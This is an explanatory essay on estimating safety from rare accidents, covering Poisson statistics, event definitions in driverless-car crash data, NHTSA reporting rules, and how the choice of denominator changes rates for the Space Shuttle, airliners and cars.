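# Measuring Safety When Accidents Are Rare

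## What an accident record can tell us about risk

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of activity, such as fatal crashes per hundred million miles of driving or injuries per 200,000 hours of work. Regulators, insurers, airlines and construction firms use these rates to judge safety. They work well for common accidents but badly for rare ones, because a few more or fewer accidents, which may be due to luck, change the rate a great deal. Highway engineers, health statisticians and the people who assess nuclear plants and critical software have all had to work out what they can still conclude from a small number of accidents.

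The event is the outcome being counted, such as a fatal crash, and it needs a written definition. Exposure is the amount of activity during which the event could have happened. The denominator is the unit used to measure exposure, such as miles, trips, hours, people, or runs of a computer program. The observed rate is the number of events divided by the exposure.

### The true rate and the observed rate

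The observed accident rate describes the past. People who ask about risk usually want to know the true rate, the long-run rate the system would show if it kept operating under the same conditions. Nobody can observe the true rate directly, so the observed rate serves as an estimate, which can be poor when there are few accidents.

Road engineers distinguish the number of crashes reported at a site from the number expected there. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) explains in *Appendix D. Regression to the Mean* that crash counts vary randomly from year to year and that these variations balance out to a long-term expected average only over time. The *Highway Safety Manual* (2009) uses separate symbols for the two numbers. X is the reported count, which in its example is 5 accidents at an intersection in one year and 7 in the next, and the Greek letter μ (mu) is the expected number.

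Even when a health office has a certificate for every death in the country, the risk of death remains uncertain. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues explain in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, written for the US National Center for Health Statistics, that even a complete count is one of a large series of results that could have arisen under the same circumstances. The count is exact as a record of how many people died, but as evidence about risk it is a single draw from those possible results.

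### Four numbers

Comparing two accident records requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as hours worked, for each. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR, which has been the main safety measure in American industry for nearly fifty years. TRIR is the number of injuries and illnesses that meet a legal definition of "recordable" per 200,000 worker-hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work for a hundred people. Firms use it to choose contractors, compare themselves with their peers and evaluate managers.

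In the paper's hypothetical example, company B has 7 recordable injuries in 980,000 worker-hours, and company C has 24 in 6 million. Their rates are 1.4 and 0.8, so C looks nearly twice as safe. On the counts alone, C would look more than three times worse, so the counts need to be reported with the hours worked. But the rates alone also mislead, because they don't show how few injuries B's rate is based on. With three fewer injuries, B would also have had a rate of 0.8.

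A reader told only that one system has "half as many accidents per hour" as another cannot know whether the claim rests on three accidents or three thousand. It helps to ask first for each system's number of accidents and hours of operation.

### How far luck can move a count

The usual tool for this question is the Poisson distribution, which the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson published in 1837. One of its early uses was an accident record: in 1898 Ladislaus Bortkiewicz showed that it fitted the numbers of Prussian soldiers whom horses had kicked to death. It gives the probability of exactly k events in a period when the expected number is μ:

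P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Here μ is the true rate multiplied by the exposure, e is the constant 2.718…, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is defined as 1).

The formula comes from dividing a year into n slices, so short that none can hold more than one accident, and giving each slice the same small chance of an accident, μ/n. The chance that no slice has an accident is (1 − μ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−μ) as the slices get shorter. For a year with k accidents, there are about n^k/k! ways to choose the slices in which they fall, and each choice contributes a factor of (μ/n)^k. The n's cancel, leaving μ^k/k! times e^(−μ).

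If two chemical plants are identical in every way that matters and each has a true rate of two accidents a year, setting μ = 2 gives the following chances for either plant.

| Accidents in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 18.0% |
| 4 or more | 14.3% |

Each plant will have no accidents in about one year in seven, and four or more about as often. Suppose the first plant has none this year and the second has four. The plants are still the same, and the manager who oversees both should expect two accidents at each next year. But she will probably conclude, wrongly, that the first plant is doing something right and the second has a problem. She may order retraining at the second plant and ask the first plant's supervisor to teach everyone else his methods.

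That pattern, none at one plant and at least four at the other, occurs in only about 4% of years, but smaller gaps are much more common. The two plants have equal counts in 21% of years, so in roughly four years out of five one of them will look safer than its twin. If the company owned twenty such plants, she should expect nearly three with no accidents and nearly three with four or more each year. Any ranking of the twenty by accident count would reflect only chance.

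Hallowell and colleagues describe an even smaller case, in which a firm has one injury in its first 200,000 worker-hours and two in the next 200,000. Its injury rate has doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant. Even if the true rate stayed at one injury per period, the chance of two or more in any given period would be about 26%.

The same arithmetic applies to companies B and C. If they share one true injury rate, their pooled record (31 injuries in 6.98 million hours) implies about 4.4 expected injuries for B, which had 7. A count of 7 or more would then occur by chance about one time in seven, so the two records are reasonably consistent with equal safety. They are also consistent with B being twice as dangerous as C, and 31 injuries split this way can't support a firmer conclusion.

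### Why a safer system gives less evidence

The variance of a Poisson distribution (the average squared distance of the count from its mean) equals its mean, μ. The standard deviation, which is the typical size of the chance error, is therefore √μ, or 1/√μ as a share of the mean. Since μ is unknown, we substitute the observed count k, so the relative error of a count is about 1/√k.

With 4 accidents the relative error is 50%. With 25 it is 20%, with 100 it is 10%, and it takes 10,000 to bring it down to 1%. Halving the error takes four times as many accidents. Exposure does not appear in the formula at all, which many people find surprising: a rate based on four crashes in a billion miles is, in proportion, exactly as rough as one based on four crashes in a thousand miles. (Below about four events the shortcut itself breaks down, and at zero it gives no answer, so one needs exact limits.)

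US health statisticians turned this into a rule. For data up to 2022, they printed an asterisk in place of any ordinary death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, which corresponds to a relative error of 23% or more. Kochanek and colleagues call the threshold convenient and somewhat arbitrary, which seems right. Under the same rule, Company B's seven injuries would be too few to publish a rate, and either chemical plant would have to run for about ten years before its rate could be published.

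The safer a plant becomes, the less anyone can learn from its own accident record about how safe it is. Suppose that one of the plants cuts its true rate tenfold, from two accidents a year to 0.2. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents falls from 20 to two, and the relative error in the estimated rate rises from about 22% to 71%. The plant would have to run unchanged for a century to expect 20 accidents again.

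Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the equivalent figures for software that has never failed, which follow from the statistical rule of three. Claiming fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours with 95% confidence requires 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. Each tenfold cut in the claimed rate multiplies the required hours by ten, so a claim of fewer than one failure per 100 million hours takes 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years on a single machine.

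A long run without accidents can support a low upper limit on the accident rate, but it cannot establish the rate with much relative precision. Ten years without an accident would be strong evidence that a plant no longer has a true rate of two a year, since the chance of such a run at that rate is e^(−20), about two in a billion. But the same ten years can hardly distinguish a true rate of 0.2 a year from one of 0.02, and that may be the difference that matters for a system that could kill many people at once.

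### Confidence intervals, benchmarks and priors

A confidence interval expresses the chance error as a range around the observed rate. Kochanek and colleagues show how much its width depends on the number of deaths. In one of their examples, a cancer death rate of 186.0 per 100,000 is based on 565,469 deaths, and its 95% interval runs from 185.5 to 186.5. In another, a death rate of 39.5 per 100,000 among American Indian and Alaska Native girls aged one to four is based on 50 deaths, and the interval runs from 29.3 to 52.1.

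The "95%" describes the method used to calculate the interval. If one could rerun the same circumstances many times and calculate an interval from each resulting count, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Many people take it to mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside the one interval they have. Kochanek and colleagues use that looser wording in an earlier passage, and Ladkin explains confidence levels in much the same way. The looser wording does little harm when the count is large, but it can do a lot when there are only three or four events, because a statement about the probable value of the true rate depends on what one believed before seeing the record, and the interval doesn't take that into account.

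A benchmark is the rate against which a system is compared. For a self-driving car, it might be the crash rate of human drivers in the same city. A benchmark is useful only if it covers the same kind of event under similar conditions. It is usually an observed rate too, with its own count and exposure, but sometimes a technical standard sets a maximum failure rate. A benchmark set this way has no chance error, so all the uncertainty comes from the system's own record.

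A prior is a probability distribution that describes what one believes about the true rate before considering the accident record. For a critical computer system, it can draw on the kinds of evidence that Littlewood and Wright list in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*: experience with similar earlier systems, the quality of the development process, testing, and expert judgement.

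Suppose the manager of the chemical plants knows from long experience that nine plants in ten have a true rate of two accidents a year and that the tenth, a bad plant, has a rate of four. One plant then records exactly four accidents in a year. The probability of that count is 19.5% at a bad plant and 9.0% at an ordinary one, a ratio of a little over two. Her prior probability that this plant is bad was 10%, and it should rise to about 19%. That is a good reason to look more closely at the plant, but not to fire anybody. If her prior had been 50%, the same four accidents would have raised it to 68%. The usual complaint against priors is that the answer depends heavily on them when there is little data. The complaint is fair, but ignoring the prior does not remove the problem, as the example of the manager who judged her two plants on a single year's count shows.

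### What the Poisson model assumes

The formula depends on three assumptions, none of which holds for real records: the true rate stays constant, events are independent, and the record contains every event.

Hallowell and colleagues accept that the hours on a building site are not equally dangerous, but argue that the differences average out over enough exposure. That holds as long as the mix of dangerous and easy hours stays the same, because Poisson counts with different means still add up to a Poisson count. It fails when the mix changes, and a change can be hard to foresee. Ladkin describes critical software with a maintenance mode in which it routinely fails to do its critical job. A special combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the operating history that a customer receives will usually contain no hours in it. If the customer's own inputs match the history except that this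 combination occasionally occurs, the software will fail in a way that the history gave no reason to expect. In another of his cases, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all, but it stopped working as intended soon after they switched on a GPS jammer.

Accidents aren't independent when they share a cause, as when one icy morning leads to a dozen crashes or a manufacturer fits the same faulty part to a whole fleet. Software failures can also depend on earlier events, because a program builds up internal state as it runs. Ladkin points out that an operating system microseconds from an inevitable crash is in a very different state from one that has just started, yet the Poisson model treats the two moments alike. Linked events usually make counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, which statisticians call overdispersion, and 1/√k then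 understates the relative uncertainty.

Complete counting may be the hardest condition to check. Ladkin asks for perfect failure detection, including the detection of failures that other failures mask. But an incomplete record can look complete. If the staff at one of the chemical plants report each accident with a probability of one half, their yearly counts will still follow a Poisson distribution, but with a mean of one instead of two. Nobody could detect the missing accidents from the counts alone, and the plant would seem twice as safe as an identical plant where staff reported every accident. If a new supervisor then persuaded everyone to report, the observed rate would double with no change in the danger.

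For these reasons, one should usually treat the Poisson error as a minimum. If a count is too small to support a conclusion even when the Poisson assumptions hold, it will rarely be large enough in practice.

To make or judge a safety claim, one therefore first decides which events count and which denominator to use. One then calculates upper and lower limits for the accident rate and compares it with a benchmark, allowing for the effects of short observation periods, linked accidents and rare disasters. If there are still too few accidents, near misses, tests that make failures more frequent, and other evidence may help. Reported AI incidents are then used as a hard test case for all these steps, and the final question is what accident figures can support.

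## Deciding which events count

Company B's seven injuries were only the "recordable" ones, and a looser definition would have given a larger number for the same work. Anyone defining the event has to decide how bad an outcome must be, whether the system must have caused it, whose harm counts and who reports it. If these decisions differ between two systems, a comparison of their rates may show only the difference in definitions.

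Driverless cars make a useful example because the choices about which events count are public. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash counts, its definitions and the human crash rates it uses for comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes data files that let others check the result.

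### How serious, and for whom

Waymo mainly counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Including deaths in the last category matters. If a new bumper turned ten serious injuries a year into ten deaths, a count of serious injuries alone would fall by ten, making the bumper look like an improvement.

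Someone also has to judge how serious each injury is. In American crash data this is usually a police officer, who picks a letter on a five-point scale from K (killed) to O (no apparent injury). Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, point out that these officers have no medical training and sometimes arrive after the ambulance has left. States also define the "disabling injury" level differently. Deaths are much easier to classify, so there is good reason to count them separately even when there are few.

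A driverless taxi is empty on its way to its next passenger, so counting only injuries to its own occupants would understate the harm in its crashes. Waymo therefore classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. A similar choice affects its airbag figures. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction is 95% when only airbags in the Waymo car are counted.

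Counting injured people instead of crashes would give more weight to crashes that hurt more people, but the injury rate would depend on the size of the fleet. Suppose a fleet car and a private car each drive 100 miles and collide, injuring two people. The fleet's rate is two injured people per 100 miles. If both cars belong to the fleet, its rate is two per 200 miles, which is half as high for the same driving.

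### Involvement or fault

When an automated vehicle and another vehicle collide, the other vehicle usually hits the automated one. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyses 1,493 crashes that companies reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, between July 2021 and June 2025. The automated vehicle was struck in 97% of rear-end crashes and in 94% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. It was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the automated system engaged.

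Waymo counts all of these crashes regardless of fault and publishes a separate breakdown by type of crash. Counting them all seems the better choice for a main figure. A car can cause a rear-end crash by stopping for no good reason, even though the other car hits it. Fault is also a legal judgement, and the company may hold much of the evidence for it. The human crash data also include drivers who were hit by someone else, so removing such crashes from only one side would bias the comparison.

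Two careful analysts could get different totals from the same federal reports if they define involvement in a crash differently. Under the federal reporting rules, a car is involved if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to a crash between other vehicles, even if it touched nothing. Waymo leaves these no-contact crashes out of its comparison, along with crashes in which its car was legally parked, because police data would not include its car in either case.

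### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Another mistake is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. In an example on Waymo's page, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. If a driverless car drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the company records one crash in 100 miles. Compared with the figure of 0.5, its car looks twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although it crashed as often as each of them did.

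National crash rates depend on whether you count crashes or the vehicles in them. The United States had 5,930,496 police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts a crash whenever one of its vehicles is involved, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. A fleet that crashed as often as the average vehicle would look about 78% worse than average if compared with the first.

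Official summaries often list crashes rather than vehicles, so the mistake is easy to make. Neither rate is wrong in itself. Someone estimating how many crashes the highway patrol will have to attend would want the rate of 1.9.

### Crashes that never reach the police

Human drivers often settle a dented bumper between themselves without reporting it. A driverless car's sensors record the same kind of crash, and its operator has had to report far smaller crashes than most drivers would. Comparing the two fairly requires estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

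Waymo's page gives two figures for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%, and cites Blincoe and colleagues for both. They estimate that police records omit 59.7% of the 2019 crashes that damaged vehicles but injured nobody, or about 6.5 million of 10.9 million. The 60% is this estimate rounded. The 69.7% is probably a misprint for 59.7%, since Waymo's adjacent figure for injury crashes, 31.9%, matches the study exactly. Anyone who used 69.7% to correct for unreported crashes would multiply the police count by 3.3 instead of 2.5.

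Under-reporting falls as injuries get worse. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police records miss 34% of people with minor injuries, 27% of those with moderate injuries and 6% of those with serious ones. They assume that the records include every death.

These corrections are rough. In 2009 and 2010, a contractor for NHTSA interviewed about 2,300 households that had been in a crash in the previous year. Their answers implied that roughly 36% of damaged vehicles whose occupants were unhurt were never reported to the police. Insurance records showed many more claims than the survey did. The researchers trusted the insurers' figures more, so their final estimate was much higher. The 2019 estimate reuses rates from that work.

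Some crashes are also missing because the police chose not to file a report. States set minimum amounts of damage for reporting a crash, from $300 in Arizona to $1,000 in California and $3,000 in Vermont, so a $600 dent could enter the official record in Phoenix but not in Los Angeles. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that a confidence interval for its injury correction would be hard to calculate.

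For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo gives a rate of 0.67 crashed vehicles per million miles for its own cars, 82% lower than its corrected human rate of 3.77. If Waymo corrected the police figure by dividing it by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6, and the rate for its cars would still be 74% lower.

For minor damage, the direction of the error could easily change. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 19.3 million vehicles were in property-damage-only crashes in 2019, while police records contain 4.4 million such crashes. Comparing every dent a fleet reported with the police count would combine two errors, comparing vehicles with crashes and leaving out crashes missing from police records. A fleet with an exactly average record would then look 4.4 times as bad as it was.

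### When the reporting rule changes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes under its Standing General Order. At first, the order covered any crash that caused property damage, however small. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, kept the broad definition of a crash but shortened the list of crashes that companies must report.

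For automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves, a company must still report within five days any crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow-away or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. Companies therefore don't have to report low-damage crashes in which someone else hits the automated vehicle and nobody goes to hospital.

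NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary car, because "fender bender" reports rarely help its investigations. That is a reasonable aim for an early-warning system, and NHTSA says it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new version no longer requires some reports and does little about companies that under-report.

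It is hard to say how many crashes the change removes from the reports. NHTSA expects companies to spend about 12,000 fewer hours a year on reporting, but much of that reduction comes from ending duplicate and empty reports. Wiacek's data give some idea of how many crashes could be affected. In about 63% of the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the automated one, sideswiped it while going the same way, or reversed into it. Only those with little damage and no serious consequences would be removed, and Wiacek gives no repair costs.

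Suppose a fleet had 100 reportable crashes a year under the old rule, and 40 of them were gentle bumps from other cars. Under the new rule, the fleet would report 60. If it drove the same miles in the same way, its reported crash rate would fall by 40%, and the company could present the drop as a safety improvement without stating anything false.

The change could affect injury counts too. Waymo states on its page that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but under the amended order an injury triggers a report only if someone goes to hospital. A company would not have to report a slow rear-end crash that did $500 of damage and left a passenger with a sore neck, if no one went to hospital. This could matter for Waymo's figures, because front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of the 167 injury crashes in its breakdown by type. Waymo (2025) records in its release notes that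 it had to work the new requirements into its data, so anyone comparing its figures from before and after June 2025 should check how it did so.

Counts also depend on how companies learn about crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send back crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. The problem is worst for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, where the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. A company that installs better monitoring can therefore end up with a worse record.

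Government statistics can shift in the same way. In 2016, NHTSA moved to a new sampling system that gave higher and more accurate counts. The official estimate of injuries in police-reported crashes rose from 2.25 million in 2010 to 2.74 million in 2019, but after allowing for the switch, Blincoe and colleagues conclude that injuries stayed roughly level.

### When low counts earn a bonus

Even with a clear definition, events can go unrecorded if somebody gains from a low count. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, paid a contractor, the Shaw Group, bonuses for low injury rates at its nuclear sites. Walter Cardin, a safety manager for the contractor, falsified the injury records. When the US Department of Justice announced his prison sentence in 2013, it put the resulting bonuses at more than $2.5 million. The evidence at his trial covered more than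 80 injuries that he had not properly recorded, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias. Some workers testified that they had received medical treatment late or not at all because of the fraud.

This evidence is unusually strong because the court could examine individual injuries. The injury rates alone would have looked good. Most suppression is probably less dramatic. If a whole crew loses its bonus after the next recordable injury, a worker with a sprained wrist has a reason not to report it, so the injury can go uncounted without anyone forging a record. Investigators can check the count against records kept for other purposes, such as medical records or compensation claims. The estimate of unreported car crashes used insurance claims in this way.

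### Choosing between a broad and a narrow definition

A broad definition includes more events, so chance has less effect on the rate. Waymo's published reductions imply roughly the following counts for its cars through June 2026.

| Event | Waymo crashes | Relative error (1/√k) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 7% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 11% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | Too few for the shortcut |

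Waymo doesn't give a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers.

The 183 crashes allow a much more precise estimate than the three, but they are further from what most people fear. The count gives a sore neck the same weight as a death. If a software update prevented twenty crashes that would each have caused a sore neck, but caused two fatal ones, the count would fall by eighteen. The count might still be a useful guide if minor crashes predicted serious ones, but that needs separate evidence.

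Broad counts are also more affected by missing reports. Correcting for unreported human injury crashes raises the benchmark by about 47%. The 7% relative error covers only chance, so it doesn't include any error in that correction. Collecting more miles would reduce the chance error but not the error from missing reports.

It makes sense to publish counts at several levels of severity and to fix the definitions before looking at the results. Otherwise, a company could try several definitions and publish the one that made it look safest. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance and waits to make each comparison until it expects to have enough miles to detect a difference.

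## Choosing the denominator

Waymo divides its crashes by miles driven, but it could also divide them by trips, hours on the road or the number of cars in its fleet. Each rate would be based on the same crashes but suit a different question. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that exposure is part of what an evaluator sets out to measure, not a correction to add afterwards.

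### Matching the unit to the question

Someone deciding whether to visit her brother needs the risk per trip, because the choice is between one trip and none. If she has decided to go and is choosing between car and train, the distance is roughly fixed, so she should compare the risk per mile. A roofer works eight hours a day whichever roof he is on, so the risk per hour is more useful to him.

A regulator usually has a fixed number of systems to watch and wants the risk per system-year. If a nuclear regulator oversees 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, it should expect about one such accident a century. A rate per unit of electricity would help someone choosing between nuclear power and coal, but it would leave out the time when a reactor is shut down for refuelling and still hazardous. Road researchers sometimes use a unit similar to the system-year.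 *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers, cites a study that measured crashes per insured vehicle-year. The study found that low-speed automatic braking cut by 43% the rate at which cars ran into the back of others.

Health officials usually want deaths per person, because they are responsible for a whole population, however its members travel. Streetsblog USA's *Safety Last* (2026) objects to the federal practice of quoting road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, because that rate falls when people drive more, even if just as many die. For public health, the objection is right. If a city allowed more homes near its offices and residents drove half as far, many fewer people might die on its roads even if deaths per mile stayed the same. But deaths per person can also mislead, since a country with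 very dangerous roads can have a low rate if few people own cars. An engineer comparing two road designs needs the rate per mile.

US crash deaths per mile fell by 64% between 1975 and 2024, while deaths per person fell by 44%, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. These figures imply that Americans drove about 56% more miles per person in 2024 than in 1975, which offset part of the gain in safety.

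The unit used to state a rate can also differ greatly from the exposure behind it. Viristar's *Limitations of Incident Rates As a Measure of Safety Performance* describes a new company with one recordable injury in its first 2,000 hours of work, which is one person's working year. Its injury rate is 100 per 200,000 hours, the same as that of a firm where a hundred people had a hundred injuries in a year.

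### The Space Shuttle by mission and by mile

The Space Shuttle is an extreme example of how much the unit matters. Scientific American counts 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, two of which ended in disaster. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in 1986 and Columbia on its way back to Earth in 2003, killing seven people each time. NASA's *Shuttle Fleet Left Mark in Space, Hearts* gives totals of 542,398,878 miles, 1,334 days in space and 852 crew members, counting astronauts once per flight.

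Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 missions, or one in 68, ended in the loss of the crew. An astronaut's risk per flight was slightly higher, at 14 deaths in 852 crew places or one in 61, because both lost crews were larger than the average of 6.3. Many astronauts flew more than once, so NASA lists only 355 individual fliers. About one in 25 of them died on the Shuttle.

Dividing the same 14 deaths by the Shuttle's 542 million miles gives 2.6 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put the American road rate at 1.20 in 2024 and 3.35 in 1976. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* gives 1.12 for the first half of 2026. Per vehicle-mile, the Shuttle was about twice as deadly as today's road traffic but less deadly than the traffic of 1976.

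To get person-miles, we multiply the distance by the average crew, which gives 3.4 billion. This assumes that large and small crews flew about equally far. The result is 0.41 deaths per 100 million person-miles. The figure for people in American passenger vehicles in 2022 was 0.54, according to Wisconsin Watch (2025), so by this measure the Shuttle was slightly safer than a car. (Wisconsin Watch prints its rates as deaths per 100,000 passenger-miles, which must be a slip for 100 million. At the printed rate, American driving would kill about 18 million people a year.)

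The table compares the Shuttle with a car on an assumed ten-mile drive at 30 miles an hour.

| Deaths per | Shuttle | US car | Shuttle rate ÷ car rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million person-trips | 16,400 | 0.054 | about 300,000 |
| Million person-hours | 69 | 0.16 | about 430 |
| 100 million person-miles | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.8 |

Chance cannot explain the differences between the rows, since every Shuttle rate in the table rests on the same two accidents.

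The mission is a much better unit than the mile for measuring the Shuttle's safety. The Shuttle averaged about 17,000 miles an hour and covered nearly all of its distance in orbit, but both accidents happened on the way up or down. If NASA had kept every mission in orbit for twice as long, the death rate per mile would have roughly halved without making the astronauts any safer. Counting missions avoids this problem because each one needed a launch and a landing. It also fits the choice astronauts face, since they have to decide whether to fly a mission.

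### Airliners and cars

A comparison per mile makes more sense for airliners, since people fly to cover distance. Wisconsin Watch gives 0.001 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles for US airlines in 2022, against the 0.54 for cars. The ratio of 540 is approximate because the airline figure has only one significant digit. The National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024) quotes a ratio of 595 over ten years.

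Converting these rates into rates per trip and per hour requires assumptions about the trips. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 33.1 million departures and 78.3 million flight-hours worldwide in 2025, or about 2.4 hours per flight. We assume that such a flight covers 1,000 miles and that the drive is still ten miles.

| Deaths per | Airliner | Car | Car rate ÷ airliner rate |
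|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million passenger-miles | 0.001 | 0.54 | 540 |
| 100 million passenger-hours | 0.4 | 16 | about 40 |
| 100 million passenger-trips | 1 | 5.4 | about 5 |

The airliner is safer in every row, but its advantage per trip is a hundredth of its advantage per mile because the flight covers a hundred times the distance of the drive.

A fivefold advantage can disappear in a single bad year. In January 2025 an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan airport collided with an army helicopter, and all 64 people on the airliner died. US air travel totaled 773 billion miles in 2023, according to USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* If the 2025 total was similar, these deaths come to 0.008 per 100 million passenger-miles, still about 65 times lower than the rate for cars. For 1,000-mile flights, however, that is 8 deaths per 100 million trips, which is worse than the ten-mile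 drive.

World figures are close to that. In *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, puts the number of airline passengers in 2025 at about 5 billion. ICAO counted 387 deaths that year, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, so about one person died for every 13 million who boarded. McDowell News' *Flying High, Low Risk* reports that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study found nearly the same rate for 2018 to 2022, one death per 13.7 million boardings.

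Counting flights is also different from counting passengers. ICAO reported that fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, with 260 of the 2025 deaths in one accident. This rate gives a cargo plane with a crew of three the same weight as a full airliner. That suits an engineer who wants to know how often aircraft crash, but it is less useful to a passenger.

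These figures leave out private flying, which is far more dangerous. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight-hours for general aviation in 2024, and no fatal accidents for the major scheduled airlines. Hours suit private flying better than miles, because a student pilot may practise for two hours and land where she started.

### Why distance flatters long flights

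Boeing lists 36 jet accidents in 2025. Of these, 20 happened during take-off, approach or landing and six during cruise, although a typical flight spends most of its time in cruise. All three fatal accidents on the list were in the first group. (Boeing left out Air India Flight 171, because the accident's category was still undetermined.)

Suppose that take-off and landing together carry a risk a, and each mile in between adds a small risk b. A flight of d miles then has a risk of

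a + bd

and its risk per mile is a/d + b. As the flight gets longer, a/d shrinks, so the rate per mile falls even though the total risk rises.

In an invented example, take-off and landing kill 9 in every billion passengers, and each 1,000 miles of cruising kills one more. A 500-mile flight then has a risk of death of 9.5 in a billion, or 19 in a billion per 1,000 miles. A 5,000-mile flight has a risk of 14 in a billion, or 2.8 in a billion per 1,000 miles. The long flight's risk per mile is nearly seven times lower, but a passenger is about 47% more likely to die on it than on the short flight.

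The same numbers can be used to compare a direct flight with a connecting one, a choice travellers often face. A direct flight of 3,000 miles has a risk of 12 in a billion. Changing planes halfway adds another take-off and landing, which raises the risk to 21 in a billion over the same distance. Someone who knew only the airline's average rate per mile would think the two routes were equally safe.

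Rates per hour have a milder version of this problem. Boeing's totals since 1959 give an average jet flight of just under two hours, compared with 2.4 hours in 2025. If the risk per departure stayed the same, the longer flights would lower the accident rate per hour by about 17%. This is a good reason to publish airline accident rates per departure, as Boeing and ICAO do.

### When twice the exposure is not twice the risk

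Dividing by miles assumes that a driver who covers twice as many miles should have twice as many crashes, which is true only if the extra miles are as risky as the others. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted 1.56 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles on rural roads in 2024 and 1.01 on urban roads. Rural roads carried 31% of the miles and had 41% of the deaths. If ten percentage points of the country's driving moved from rural to urban roads, the national rate would fall by about 5% without any road becoming safer.

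Where a driverless taxi goes depends on its stage of development. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a San Francisco fleet that did its early driving in areas where human drivers crash less often than the county average. After opening as a commercial service, the fleet drove more in dense districts. Human drivers covering the same new mix of locations would have had a crash rate more than 30% above the county average. Such a fleet could improve its driving and still report more crashes per mile.

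Studies of older drivers have a related problem, which researchers call low-mileage bias. Older drivers tend to have more crashes per mile than middle-aged ones, but they also drive less, and people of any age who drive little do a larger share of their driving on city streets with junctions and parked cars. Suppose everyone has four crashes per million miles in the city and one per million on motorways. A retired man drives 2,500 miles a year in the city and 500 on motorways, so his expected rate is 3.5 crashes per million miles. His daughter commutes, driving 3,000 miles a year in the city and 12,000 on motorways, so her expected rate is 1.6. He looks more than twice as dangerous per mile, although they drive equally well. She should expect more crashes per year, 0.024 compared with his 0.011.

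A fairer study would compare older drivers with younger ones who drive about as far on the same kinds of road. Even then, the bias can return if drivers estimate their own mileage. A woman who drives 3,000 miles but guesses 1,500 would be counted in the low-mileage group, and her calculated crash rate would be twice her true rate.

For cyclists, the risk per mile seems to depend on how many other people are cycling. Injuries tend to rise more slowly than the amount of cycling, a pattern known as safety in numbers. Researchers often model injuries as proportional to the amount of cycling raised to a power below one. With a power of 0.4, for example, doubling the amount of cycling would lead to 32% more injuries but 34% fewer per mile.

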